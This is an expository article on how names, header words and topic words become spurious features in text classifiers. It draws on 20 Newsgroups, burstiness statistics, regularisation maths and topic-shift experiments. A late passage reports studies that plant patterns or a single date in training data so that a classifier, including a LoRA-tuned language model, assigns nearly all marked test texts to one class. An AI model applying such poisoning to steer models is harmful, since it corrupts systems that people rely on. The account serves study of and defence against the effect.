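# Document-specific words as spurious features in text classifiers

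## Class signals and document-specific words: the 20 Newsgroups example

A text classifier is a program that assigns documents to categories. Text classifiers can filter spam, separate favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones, or flag abusive comments. To build one, developers collect documents whose categories they already know and label each one with its category. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Finally, they measure its accuracy on test documents that were not used in training.

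The classifier computes its answer from features, which are measurable properties of a document, usually words or parts of words. Training gives weight to any feature that correlates with a label, whatever the reason. A word may correlate with a category because writers need it for that kind of text, or because two or three people wrote and signed a large share of the training documents. A classifier that relies on the signatures will do well on other documents by the same people and badly on documents by anyone else.

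### Word weights and language models

The simplest classifiers in wide use treat a document as a "bag of words", ignoring word order and keeping only a count for each word in the vocabulary. Training gives every word a weight. To classify a document, the program multiplies each word's count by that word's weight and adds the products to get a score *s*. Logistic regression, a standard method of this type, then converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). Each additional occurrence of a word changes the score by the same amount, whatever the words around it.

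Because the classifier has one weight per word, anyone can look up which words it relies on. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) examined the weights of a logistic regression that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive weights, while "boring" and "failure" had large negative ones. The surname "Spielberg" also had a positive weight, and "seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a more negative weight than "failure".

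A language model is a neural network that its developers first train to predict words in very large amounts of ordinary text. To turn it into a classifier, they add a new layer that outputs the categories and continue training on labelled documents. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021) did this with XLM-R, a model that covers many languages. The new layer started with random values, and training adjusted it together with the rest of the model. This type of classifier can use context, so "good" can count in a film's favour in one sentence and against it after "not". It has no list of word weights to look up, so researchers have to estimate afterwards how much each word contributed.

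### Three kinds of predictive word

Rönnqvist and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise genre, which corpus linguists call register. A genre is a class of texts that share a communicative purpose, such as news reports, instructions or reviews, whatever their topic. Their data came from a collection of nearly 50,000 web texts in eight classes. For each class, they listed the words that contributed most to correct predictions. The list for how-to texts includes "how", "tips" and "tutorial", while the list for narrative texts, a class that covers news, includes "bundesliga", "nba", "reuters" and "afp".

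"How" and "tips" are class-level signals, meaning that they go with the category itself. People who write instructions use such words whether the subject is plumbing or tax returns, so the words should also appear in new instructions. "Bundesliga" is a topic word, which indicates that a text is about German football. Plenty of news covers football, but opinion columns and forum discussions do too, and most news is about something else. "Reuters" and "afp" are the names of news agencies, which identify a text's source. They are document-specific features, meaning words or names that mark particular documents, authors or sources and predict the label only through them.

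These boundaries depend on the task. A news agency publishes little except news, so its name is better evidence of genre than the name of a person who posted often in one forum. "Ingredients", also on the how-to list, is a topic word for cooking, but it is also a word that almost every recipe needs. When the categories are themselves topics, the classifier should use topic words. For example, "nba" would be a class-level signal for a classifier that separates basketball from ice hockey.

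### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the association comes from chance or a third factor. Researchers on text classifiers have used the word more loosely, for nearly any feature they do not want the model to rely on. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguished two situations that this usage combines. Both of their examples come from sentiment classification, which sorts reviews into positive and negative.

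Reviews that contain "Titanic" may be mostly positive in some collection because of how they were gathered. For instance, a search engine may return favourable reviews of famous films. The title and the positive label are then correlated through a common cause, and the title has no effect on the label. Joshi and colleagues call this a type 1 dependence. The word "not" is also correlated with one of the labels, but because it changes what a sentence means and therefore the correct label. This is a type 2 dependence, and human readers rely on it too.

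Two quantities borrowed from the theory of causation make the contrast exact. Both concern the true label, meaning the one a careful reader would give, rather than a classifier's output.

- The probability of necessity starts from a text that contains the word and has label *y*. It is the probability that the label would stop being *y* if some other word that fits the context replaced this one.
- The probability of sufficiency starts from a text that lacks the word and has a different label. It is the probability that the label would become *y* if the word were there.

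Averaged over contexts, "Titanic" has probabilities of necessity and sufficiency at or close to zero. Replacing it with another title leaves a review just as favourable, with exceptions such as a review that calls a film as good as *Titanic*. "Not" has a high probability of necessity because removing it often reverses a judgement, but a low probability of sufficiency because its presence alone does little to determine a review's sentiment. A good classifier should therefore ignore "Titanic" and use "not" together with the words around it.

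Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. This makes both "not" and "Titanic" spurious, and they concede that the definition may be too strict, because context can modify the effect of almost any word. For names and topic words, it is more practical to call a feature spurious only if it is associated with the label in the training data for reasons that need not hold in new data. "Titanic" is spurious in this sense, but "not" is spurious only to the extent that the choices of the people who wrote or collected the texts made it more common with one label than its meaning accounts for. In real data, the two dependences often occur together in one word.

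### Useful features and relevant features

A feature can be useful for prediction without causing the outcome. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of moonlight and tides. The phase of the moon affects both the brightness of the night and the tidal range, so brightness will continue to predict the tide fairly well even though it has no influence on it. Bell and Wang analysed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few defined spuriousness in causal terms. The researchers who wrote these papers objected to a correlation on one of four grounds: it was irrelevant to the task, it failed to generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it caused social harm.

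The first two grounds are usefulness and relevance, and a feature can easily have one without the other. A feature is useful if it separates the classes in the data at hand, and relevant if it belongs to the class. "Seagal" is useful in Wang and Culotta's reviews but irrelevant to whether a review is positive. People seem to find relevance easy to judge, at least for single words, since two annotators who marked words as genuine or spurious for Wang and Culotta agreed on about 96% of them. A training procedure can detect only usefulness. Test accuracy also measures usefulness when the test texts come from the same collection, because "spielberg" goes with praise there too. A classifier that relies on this word can go wrong when Spielberg makes a bad film. Problems can also arise sooner and affect other people. In data on abusive comments, the names of ethnic groups may go with the abusive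 label because those groups are frequent targets, and a classifier may then flag harmless comments that mention them.

### The 20 Newsgroups data

The best-known demonstration uses a 1990s collection of posts from newsgroups, the public discussion boards of Usenet, a network older than the web. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999), the collection holds 1,000 posts from each of 20 groups, on subjects from ice hockey to cryptography, and about 4% went to more than one group. The label of a post is the group it came from. Each post is a complete message, with a header of technical lines at the top, often a signature at the bottom, and quotations from earlier posts in between.

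Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, distributes 18,846 of the posts, and its documentation uses them to warn users. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, from an older edition of that documentation, uses four groups: atheism, miscellaneous religion, computer graphics and space. The 2,034 training posts contain 34,118 different words. The test posts are later, from after a fixed date. The classifier is naive Bayes, a bag-of-words method that estimates how frequent each word is in each group and assigns a new post to the group whose frequencies make it most probable.

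They report the result as a macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the posts assigned to a group that belong there. Recall is the share of the group's posts that the classifier found. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If a classifier assigns 100 posts to atheism, 80 of them correctly, and the test set has 160 atheism posts, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.50 and F1 is about 0.62, closer to the lower of the two. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

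On complete posts the classifier scored 0.882. When the developers stripped headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts, the same classifier scored 0.773. They then stripped the training posts as well and trained a new classifier, which scored 0.770, so retraining recovered none of the loss. If the original classifier had failed to use good evidence in the body of the posts only because the headers were easier to learn from, a classifier trained on the bodies alone should have scored higher than 0.773.

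The difference of about 0.11 roughly measures what the stripped material contributed, but not all of that material was spurious. The header includes the subject line, which often states the post's topic most plainly, and quotations contain ordinary discussion of the topic. Stripping also makes many posts much shorter. The developers still recommend stripping and regard the lower score as more realistic.

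Their lists of the top ten features for each group show what the stripped parts had supplied. The list for atheism is "sgi", "livesey", "atheists", "writes", "people", "caltech", "com", "god", "keith" and "edu". The list for miscellaneous religion includes "sandvik" and "kent", and the one for space includes "henry" and "toronto" next to "moon" and "nasa". In the current edition, scikit-learn's *Real world datasets*, the three scores are unchanged, but the printed lists for all four groups consist mostly of words like "the", "to" and "of", which don't distinguish the groups. The accompanying text still explains that some features match the names and e-mail addresses of people posting at the time.

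scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* gives better current evidence about the names themselves. It applies a different linear classifier to the same four groups and ranks words by their weight multiplied by their average frequency. The top word for atheism is "keith", ahead of "god" and "atheists", and "caltech" comes fifth. The developers print one of the posts responsible, in which Jon Livesey, writing from an sgi.com address, replies to Keith Allan Schneider at caltech.edu. The two argue about whether animals that act on instinct can be moral. The body of the post hardly mentions atheism, yet the post contains every word on the older top-ten list for atheism except "god".

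### Formatting and names

The spurious features in these lists have different origins, and they would fail in new texts for different reasons.

| Examples | Where they occur | Kind of feature |
|---|---|---|
| "orbit", "nasa", "graphics", "atheists" | discussion and subject lines | class-level signal, since the classes are topics |
| "posting", "host", "lines", "organization" | names of header fields | formatting |
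| "article", "writes" | the line that introduces a quotation | formatting |
| "livesey", "keith", "sandvik" | senders' names, addresses and quotations | document-specific (author) |
| "sgi", "caltech" | e-mail addresses | document-specific (institution) |

Formatting words come from software and posting habits, and they occur in messages by many people. They separate the groups only when one group's messages include a given header line more often than another's. Names depend on who was active in a group during the months the collection covers. "Edu" and "com" fall between formatting words and names, because they show only whether a sender wrote from a university or a company.

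A formatting word can appear in much of one class and almost none of the other. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate atheism posts from Christianity posts, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. The classifier had no readable weight for each word, so they used LIME, their method for estimating how much each word contributed to a single prediction. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting", which comes from a header line that names the sender's machine, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. If the two classes are about equal in size, the word appears in over 40% of atheism posts and under 1% of Christianity posts.

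The test posts had the same peculiarity. Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (2016) describes a similar experiment with another type of classifier, which had 92.4% test accuracy. "Posting" occurs in almost 20% of the test posts, but in only two from the Christianity group. In one atheism post, deleting "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the same header line, lowered the estimated probability of atheism from 0.57 to about 0.31.

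Ribeiro and colleagues found that, with the headers removed, the classifier picked out the proper names of prolific posters, which would not generalise either. Names can survive in the body of a message, as in Livesey's post, which contains the line "In article …, keith@cco.caltech.edu (Keith Allan Schneider) writes". Scikit-learn's fuller filter also removes quotations and signatures, though its developers warn that it is far from perfect. Another version of the collection, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, drops most header lines but keeps "From" and "Subject", so the sender's name remains in every post.

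To test whether the classifier's 94% accuracy held outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They compared the original classifier with one trained on a cleaned version of the posts, from which they had manually removed many of the features that would not generalise.

| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
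|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little about religion that it could apply there. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by their newsgroup scores would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Headers and names explain only part of the original classifier's fall from 94.0% to 57.3%, because web pages differ from Usenet posts in many ways and the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points. The 11.7-point gap between the two classifiers on the web pages is a better estimate of the harm, though it cannot be divided between formatting and names.

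## How words from a few documents come to predict a class

In the newsgroup data, "keith" ranked above "god" as evidence of atheism because people named Keith wrote or quoted many of the posts. Words can also come to predict a class by luck, or because one long document repeats them many times.

### Chance

Suppose that a collection has *K* classes of equal size and that a word unrelated to any of them occurs in *m* documents. If the documents are independent, each belongs to a given class with probability 1/*K*, and all *m* belong to it with probability (1/*K*)^*m*. Since there are *K* possible classes, the probability that all *m* documents share a class is *K* × (1/*K*)^*m*, or *K*^(1−*m*).

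A word that occurs in only a few training documents predicts their label perfectly if they all belong to the same class. With two equally common classes and three documents, the probability of this happening by chance is 2^(−2), or one in four. If 20,000 words each occur in three documents, about 5,000 of them will be perfect predictors in the training data by chance.

| Documents containing the word | Probability that all share a class (two classes) | Perfect predictors among 20,000 words (two classes) | Perfect predictors among 20,000 words (four classes) |
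|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1,250 | 78 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 39 | fewer than 1 |

A classifier can give weight to a word that predicts the class imperfectly. Among 20,000 words that each occur in ten documents of a collection evenly split between two classes, about 430 will by chance have at least nine of those documents in the same class.

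Rare words make up a large part of most vocabularies. The training set from the four newsgroups has almost 17 times as many different words as posts. When a collection has more words than documents, a linear classifier can usually fit every training label, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training documents is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned anything about the classes.

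A word associated with a class only by chance in the training documents is equally common in both classes in new documents. Relying on such words therefore lowers accuracy even on a random held-out sample from the same collection, so developers can see the drop.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test to separate luck from real association. If a word occurs *n* times, a share *p* of those occurrences comes with a given label, and the share would be *p*₀ without any association, the test computes

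*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

For two balanced classes and a word that occurs in only one of them, this reduces to *z* = √*n*. The researchers applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They tested 28,000 words, some of which would look significant by chance, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate of 1% by the number of words. For 20,000 words in two classes, the same correction requires a *z* of about 4.9, which a word confined to one class reaches after 24 occurrences. The formula *K*^(1−*m*) gives nearly the same figure. At 22 documents, the expected number of words out of 20,000 that predict a class perfectly by chance falls below 0.01. A word with 10,000 occurrences passes the test when only about 52.4% of them are in one class.

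A common alternative, pointwise mutual information, compares how common a label is among texts containing a word with how common it is overall. It ignores how often the word occurs, so words that occur only once rank at the top, and Gardner and colleagues point out that researchers have had to use arbitrary cutoffs to remove them. Their test avoids this problem, but it can show only that an association is unlikely to be due to chance, so both "god" and "keith" could pass it.

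The calculation also changes when documents are not independent. Suppose a word occurs in ten posts, five by each of two people, and each person writes in only one of two newsgroups. All ten posts then share a class whenever the two people use the same group, which has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/512. Among 20,000 such words, about 10,000 would be perfect predictors instead of 39. The exponent in the formula should therefore be based on the number of independent authors, not the number of documents. If all ten posts come from one of these people, a perfect association is certain. Events have a similar effect, because ten reports on one earthquake will probably all name the same town and belong to the same class. When authors write in several groups, or an event appears in several classes, the probability lies between these extremes.

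### Burstiness

A word that has occurred once in a document also tends to occur there again, a pattern called burstiness. Pierrehumbert (2012), in *Burstiness of Verbs and Derived Nouns*, explains that people reuse a topic's words as they elaborate on it. Once they change the topic, those words may disappear for a long time.

Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured the effect in Associated Press news stories. He split each story in half and, for each word, counted the stories that contained it in both halves, in only one half or in neither. The counts for "hostages" in 1990 were as follows.

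| | In the second half | Not in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| In the first half | 638 | 505 |
| Not in the first half | 557 | 76,787 |

The word occurs in the second half of 638 + 557 = 1,195 of the 78,487 stories, a probability of about 0.015, which Church calls the prior. Of the 638 + 505 = 1,143 stories with the word in the first half, 638 also have it in the second, so the adapted probability is about 0.56. A story with the word in its first half is thus about 37 times as likely to have it in the second half as a story picked at random.

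The increase is much larger for some words than for others. "Noriega" is the surname of the Panamanian ruler whom US forces captured in January 1990.

| Word (AP, 1990) | Prior | Adapted probability | Adapted divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.0079 | 0.71 | 90 |
| hostages | 0.015 | 0.56 | 37 |
| except | 0.016 | 0.049 | 3.1 |
| John | 0.068 | 0.18 | 2.6 |

Rarity alone does not explain these differences. "Hostages" and "except" are about equally common, yet "hostages" is over ten times as likely to recur in the second half of a story. "John" behaves more like "except" than like "Noriega", because stories about many different subjects mention someone called John. Church found that the probability of a first mention depends strongly on how common a word is, but the probability of a second mention hardly depends on it.

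He checked the result with another estimate, the number of documents that contain a word at least twice divided by the number that contain it at least once. The two methods usually agree within a factor of two. If mentions were independent, as a bag-of-words model assumes, a word that occurs once with probability *p* would occur twice with probability *p*². For "Noriega", *p* is about 0.006, so about one story in 28,000 should mention him twice. The actual probability is about 0.75*p*, or one story in 220.

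Usenet discussions show a similar pattern. Pierrehumbert describes an analysis of about 200 million words from talk.origins, a newsgroup about evolution and creationism. In a sample of this text, "theory" and "also" both occurred once every 820 words on average, but "theory" was much more clustered, or "bursty". When the analysts sorted words into four groups by meaning, names such as "Darwin" and "Africa" formed the burstiest group. A word's group predicted its burstiness better than its frequency did. Nearly all words were bursty to some extent.

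Burstiness makes it easy to overestimate the evidence for a word. Suppose one long article in class A mentions Noriega 25 times and no other article mentions him. If an analyst counts tokens (individual occurrences), all 25 are in class A and *z* is 5, which passes the test corrected for 20,000 words. If the analyst counts documents, the word has occurred once and *z* is 1. A word found in only one document always falls wholly in one class, so this pattern is no evidence of an association. Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance separately. This probably matters little in SNLI, where each text is a pair of sentences, but it would matter in a collection of long articles.

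Document frequency, the number of documents in which a word occurs at least once, corrects for repetition inside a document but not across documents with a common origin. If one person signs 25 posts, the signature has a document frequency of 25. To correct for this, an analyst has to know who wrote the posts and count the authors who use each word.

### How people assemble the collection

Adding documents reduces the influence of chance if the documents are independent, but it doesn't remove an association that comes from how people chose them. Film reviews, for example, usually name the director or the star, and several reviewers write about each film. Many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews, so his name occurs mostly in favourable texts. Reviews of one bad Steven Seagal film will mostly agree, and most will mention him. In Wang and Culotta's data of 10,662 review sentences,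 the associations of "spielberg" and "seagal" with a class may therefore reflect the reception of a fairly small number of films.

The choice of sources can have the same effect on a whole class. Guo, Han and Huang (2021), in *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?*, examined a Chinese news collection in which many "sport" documents came from academic reports about Chinese sports, so words such as "Chinese", "Abstract" and "significant difference" were common in that class and became associated with it. They trained a classifier based on BERT, a language model, on four of the collection's classes, and it classified 98.92% of the test documents correctly. When given short phrases, it correctly assigned "basketball" and "athletes" to sport, but it also assigned "team" and a stock academic phrase containing "based on" and "this article" to sport. Inserting "team" into a sentence about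 education changed the prediction from education to sport.

The academic phrase is a clearer example of a spurious feature than "team", because it marks a type of source and has nothing to do with sport. Sports writers need the word "team", though people in research and education use it too. The phrases are much shorter than the training documents, so a classifier may weigh the same words differently in them than in a full article.

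A word can also predict a class because of when the documents were collected. In Church's news stories, the prior for "hostages" fell from 0.015 in 1990 to 0.0044 in 1993, while the prior for "Aristide", the surname of a Haitian president, rose from 0.0006 in 1990 to 0.0035 in 1991. The prior for "except" changed much less, from 0.016 in 1990 to 0.012 in 1993. If developers took one class from the 1990 stories and another from the 1993 stories, "hostages" would help to separate them whatever the classes were meant to be.

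In Gardner and colleagues' simple model of biased collection, a collector draws texts from a large pool in which a word is equally common in positive and negative texts. If a drawn text is negative and contains the word, the collector discards it with probability *r* and draws again. On average, the collection therefore gains 1 − *r* negative texts with the word for every positive one, so the positive share among texts with the word is 1/(2 − *r*). This share is one half when *r* = 0, two thirds when *r* = 0.5, and about 0.91 when *r* = 0.9.

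The researchers claim only that the result resembles many biases found in existing collections, not that people collect texts this way. In the model, as the collection grows, the observed share approaches 1/(2 − *r*) rather than one half. More data from the same procedure therefore makes a biased association look more certain, and test texts from that procedure share the bias.

### Repeated evidence in naive Bayes

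Naive Bayes, the method in scikit-learn's first newsgroup experiment, starts with the prior odds of class A against class B. In its usual form, it then multiplies the odds, for each token in the text, by the ratio of that word's estimated frequency in class A to its estimated frequency in class B.

For example, suppose two classes each have 1,000 training documents and the same total number of tokens, and a name occurs 12 times in one class-A document and nowhere else. Implementations usually add one to every count so that no frequency is zero. The counts for the name are then 13 in A and 1 in B, so each mention multiplies the odds in favour of A by 13. If a new document from class B mentions the name four times, those odds rise by a factor of 13⁴, or 28,561. A word that is a real sign of class B, and three times as frequent there as in A, would have to occur ten times to outweigh the four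 mentions.

Repetition affects this calculation during both training and classification. One document's 12 mentions produce a factor of 13 in training, and the program applies that factor four times during classification. A variant of naive Bayes records only whether each word occurs in a document. If a word occurs in one class-A document and no class-B documents, adding one to each count gives a factor of 2, which the program applies once.

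Church's results indicate that once a document has mentioned the name, the evidence from a second mention depends on how likely a repetition is in each class. If the name is as likely to recur in a class-B document as in a class-A document, the correct factor for a second mention is 1. Naive Bayes uses 13 because it treats each mention as an independent observation.

### A rare name in logistic regression

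Logistic regression adjusts all its weights together, so it doesn't simply add up separate estimates for words that occur together. During training, each document changes the weights of the words it contains. The size of the change depends on the word's count and on the error, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier currently gives to the correct label. Developers usually add regularisation, a penalty on large weights. A common form is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a word that occurs in only one class, training then ends when

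λ × weight = sum over documents of (count × error),

ignoring the sign of the weight.

A small example shows how a name can take weight from a class word. Ten posts about atheism each contain "atheists" once, and ten posts about computer graphics each contain "pixel" once. Without any names and with λ = 1, "atheists" gets a weight of 1.63 and "pixel" gets −1.63. Now suppose three of the atheism posts also mention "keith" five times each and, to keep the classes symmetrical, three of the graphics posts mention another name five times each.

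With the names added, the weight of "atheists" falls to 1.43. "Keith" has a weight of only 0.42, but five mentions add 2.11 to the score, more than "atheists" adds. In the three posts that mention Keith, the error drops from 0.16 to 0.03, so these posts now contribute very little to the weight of "atheists".

Suppose the classifier then receives a graphics post that contains "pixel" once and quotes Keith five times. The table gives the probability of atheism it computes for this post at three penalty strengths. In the last column, both training and classification count each word at most once per post.

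| λ | Weight of "atheists" | Score added by five mentions of "keith" | Probability of atheism | Probability if each word counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 2.57 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.11 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

A stronger penalty reduces both weights, but it reduces the class word's more. The penalty depends only on the weight, so a word that occurs five times can change the score as much as a word that occurs once, with a fifth of the weight. In this example, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and raising it further increases the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. Counting each word once keeps the answer correct at all three strengths.

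Some documents contain no class word. If the three posts about Keith contained only his name, five times each, the five mentions would add 3.13 to the score at λ = 1. The number of other posts would not change this as long as the two classes stayed balanced and no other post mentioned Keith. Real posts contain many other words, which would share the weight. Even so, a name can keep its influence in a very large collection if it does not appear in documents from the other class.

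Regularisation is also limited when a spurious feature accompanies a genuine one, because a squared penalty is smaller when the weight is divided between them than when it is all on the genuine feature. A weight of 2 on one word adds 4 units to the penalty, while weights of 1 on each of two words that always occur together add 2 units in total and give the same score.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a related result for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They divided each input into a core part, which determines the correct answer, and a spurious part, which is merely correlated with the core. They measured reliance on the spurious part by replacing the core with one from an unrelated example and computing how much the model's output still varied with the original answer. With no penalty and more examples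 than features, this reliance is zero on average. It rises as the penalty increases from zero, and is still rising at the penalty that gives the lowest error on test data from the same source. A very strong penalty brings reliance back towards zero, but only because it shrinks all the outputs towards zero.

The proof assumes normally distributed data and many more examples than features, and the experiments used synthetic data and images. Under the proof's assumptions, developers who choose λ the usual way, by taking the value with the lowest ordinary test error, will get a model that still relies somewhat on the spurious part. This reliance lowers the test error because the spurious part is correlated with the answer in the test data.

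Another common precaution is a minimum document frequency, which removes every word that occurs in fewer than a fixed number of documents. In a two-class collection, a minimum of ten removes most words that occur in only one class by chance, and all words whose high counts come from a few long documents. But it also removes rare words that are really associated with a class, which in a small set of reviews may include words as informative as "masterpiece". It does not remove the names of prolific authors or header words such as "posting", because they occur in many documents.

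### Rare patterns in neural networks

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested whether neural networks learn a pattern that occurs in only a few training images. They used three collections with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each, chose one class and added a fixed pattern to a few of its images. The patterns were either small shapes or random noise spread over the whole image. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 1 divided by the number of classes (0.1 for ten classes).

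With the strongest noise pattern, three marked images were enough to substantially increase this count in all six combinations of collection and class that the researchers tested. In some cases one marked image among 60,000 had a clear effect. Ordinary test accuracy hardly changed. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% in all the networks, however many images they had marked. Adding the pattern to test images lowered accuracy even in networks trained without it, and accuracy fell further once training included about 10 to 100 marked images.

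They also tested natural backgrounds, using photographs of objects in different surroundings. They removed every training image with one type of surroundings, such as autumn scenery, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such images were enough to make the network assign significantly more photographs of other objects in those surroundings to that class. Even a single photograph can have such an effect. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier face classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

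They explain the result with a simplified model based on linear regression. Reliance on a spurious pattern rises sharply once a few examples contain it, if the pattern is strong compared with the random variation in the same part of the input. A rare name in text seems to meet this condition, because its count is zero in every document that doesn't mention it. Weight decay (a squared penalty) and random noise added to the inputs reduced the networks' reliance on the pattern, but neither eliminated that reliance.

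These experiments used only images, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to other tasks. The networks learned small patterns less readily than patterns spread over the whole image, and a name mentioned once in a long article is probably more like a small pattern. The experiments therefore don't show that three documents are enough to teach a text classifier a name.

Later experiments on text show that a single word can control a classifier, though the word they used was not rare. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained language models on labelled texts with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small number of added parameters. In one experiment, they inserted a single date at a random place in every training text of one class, then inserted a date in all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class. A model trained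 without the dates assigned 14,003 of these test texts to class 0. A model trained with dates in the class 0 texts assigned 24,686 to class 0, or almost 99%, and one trained with dates in the class 1 texts assigned 24,488 to class 1.

The researchers marked either none of the texts or at least 25% of them, and 25% is far more than a few documents. They call a word spurious if it leaves much less uncertainty about the label than other words do, and they report that such words are unusual in ordinary collections. But they had first removed every word that occurs in fewer than 50 texts, and rare words are the most likely to predict a label perfectly by chance.

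A 2026 post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, gives some evidence on what counteracts a planted word. The experimenters trained language models on texts in which two features always occurred together, so either could explain the labels, and then tested them on texts in which the features conflicted. Some features were words inserted once per text, such as "walnut" or the invented word "vornetic". Training the whole model often gave such planted marks more influence than their effect on the model's average internal activity would suggest. The effect of adding training texts that contradicted the stronger feature depended on the number of those texts, not their share of the data. This fits the logistic-regression example, in which posts without Keith's name left its weight unchanged. An AI system carried out much of the work, and the write-up gives the overall account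 only about an 80% chance of being correct.

Theoretical results differ for spurious features that enter by chance and those that enter through biased collection. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2023) analysed features with no correlation to the task, which a model can associate with a label only by memorising particular examples. They found that this memorisation depends on the model's stability, meaning how little it changes when a single example is added to or removed from the training data, and on the similarity, inside the model, between the spurious feature and the full example that contained it. They proved for two simplified models of neural networks that memorisation weakens as the model gets better at predicting new data. In their 2025 result for correlated features, by contrast, the penalty with the lowest test error preserves some of the model's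 reliance on those features. A classifier with better test performance can therefore have memorised fewer accidental words and still use names that the collection itself ties to a class.

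## Accuracy when the topics of the test texts change

Relying on names and topic words associated with a class in the training collection does not visibly reduce a classifier's accuracy when the test texts come from the same collection. To measure the harm, researchers test the classifier on texts in which the classes are associated with different topics, a change called a topic shift. Genre classification suits these experiments because a text of any genre can in principle be about any topic.

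### Newspaper articles with exchanged topics

In an early experiment, reported in *Stable Classification of Text Genres*, Petrenz and Webber (2011) used *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 to train and test classifiers that separate news reports, editorials and letters to the editor. Each genre had a single topic in the training articles. A matched test set kept this pairing, while an exchanged test set made the topic shift as large as possible by including only the other six combinations of genre and topic.

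| | News reports | Editorials | Letters | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | education | defence | medicine | 12,927 |
| Matched test set | education | defence | medicine | 6,465 |
| Exchanged test set | defence, medicine | education, medicine | education, defence | 13,710 |

Every combination within a set had the same number of articles. A classifier that recognised only the topic would get every article in the matched set right and every article in the exchanged set wrong. Guessing would get 33.3% right in both.

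Petrenz and Webber compared the features of five published methods by training the same kind of classifier on each. The two most accurate methods on the matched set used the vocabulary directly, one as a bag of words and the other as sequences of four characters. Both did significantly worse on the exchanged set, and the bag of words fell below 33.3%. The topic words must have led it to choose the wrong genre, because a classifier that had only lost its evidence would have scored about as well as guessing.

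The exchanged set is an extreme case because it contains none of the pairings of genre and topic from training. Milder shifts occur naturally. Petrenz and Webber analyzed the newspaper's archive and found that genres and topics correlate substantially and that these correlations vary over time. A genre classifier trained on older articles would therefore encounter some topic shift in newer ones.

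### Why plural nouns hurt and proper nouns did not

To find features that still work when the topics change, Petrenz and Webber started with 13 that have little to do with subject matter. These include the lengths of the text, its sentences and its words, the share of long words, and the frequencies of six words such as "I", "therefore" and "which". The researchers then added the frequencies of 36 parts of speech, grammatical types such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A program called a tagger assigns a part of speech to each word.

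| Features | Accuracy, matched test set | Accuracy, exchanged test set |
|---|---|---|
| 13 surface features | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| 13 surface features and 36 parts of speech | 87.1% | 72.5% |

Adding the parts of speech raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on the matched set but by only 1.7 on the exchanged set. The larger feature set still did better after the exchange, but most of its apparent advantage had come from the topics.

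Petrenz and Webber then separately added each part of speech to the 13 surface features. Singular nouns, plural nouns and plural proper nouns raised accuracy on the matched set but severely lowered it on the exchanged set. Adverbs and base-form verbs helped without making the classifier more sensitive to the exchange. When past-tense verbs were added, accuracy no longer differed significantly between the two test sets. The average frequencies of plural nouns and past-tense verbs explain why their effects differed so much.

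| | Plural nouns (share of words) | Past-tense verbs (share of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 8.0% | 2.9% |
| Medicine | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Defence | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| News reports | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Letters | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Editorials | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Plural nouns vary more by topic than by genre. Since all the training editorials were about defence, the classifier would have learned to treat a low number of plural nouns as a sign of an editorial. But across topics, editorials contain slightly more plural nouns than the other two genres. Past-tense verbs vary mainly by genre, and news reports, which recount events, have about twice as many as editorials on average.

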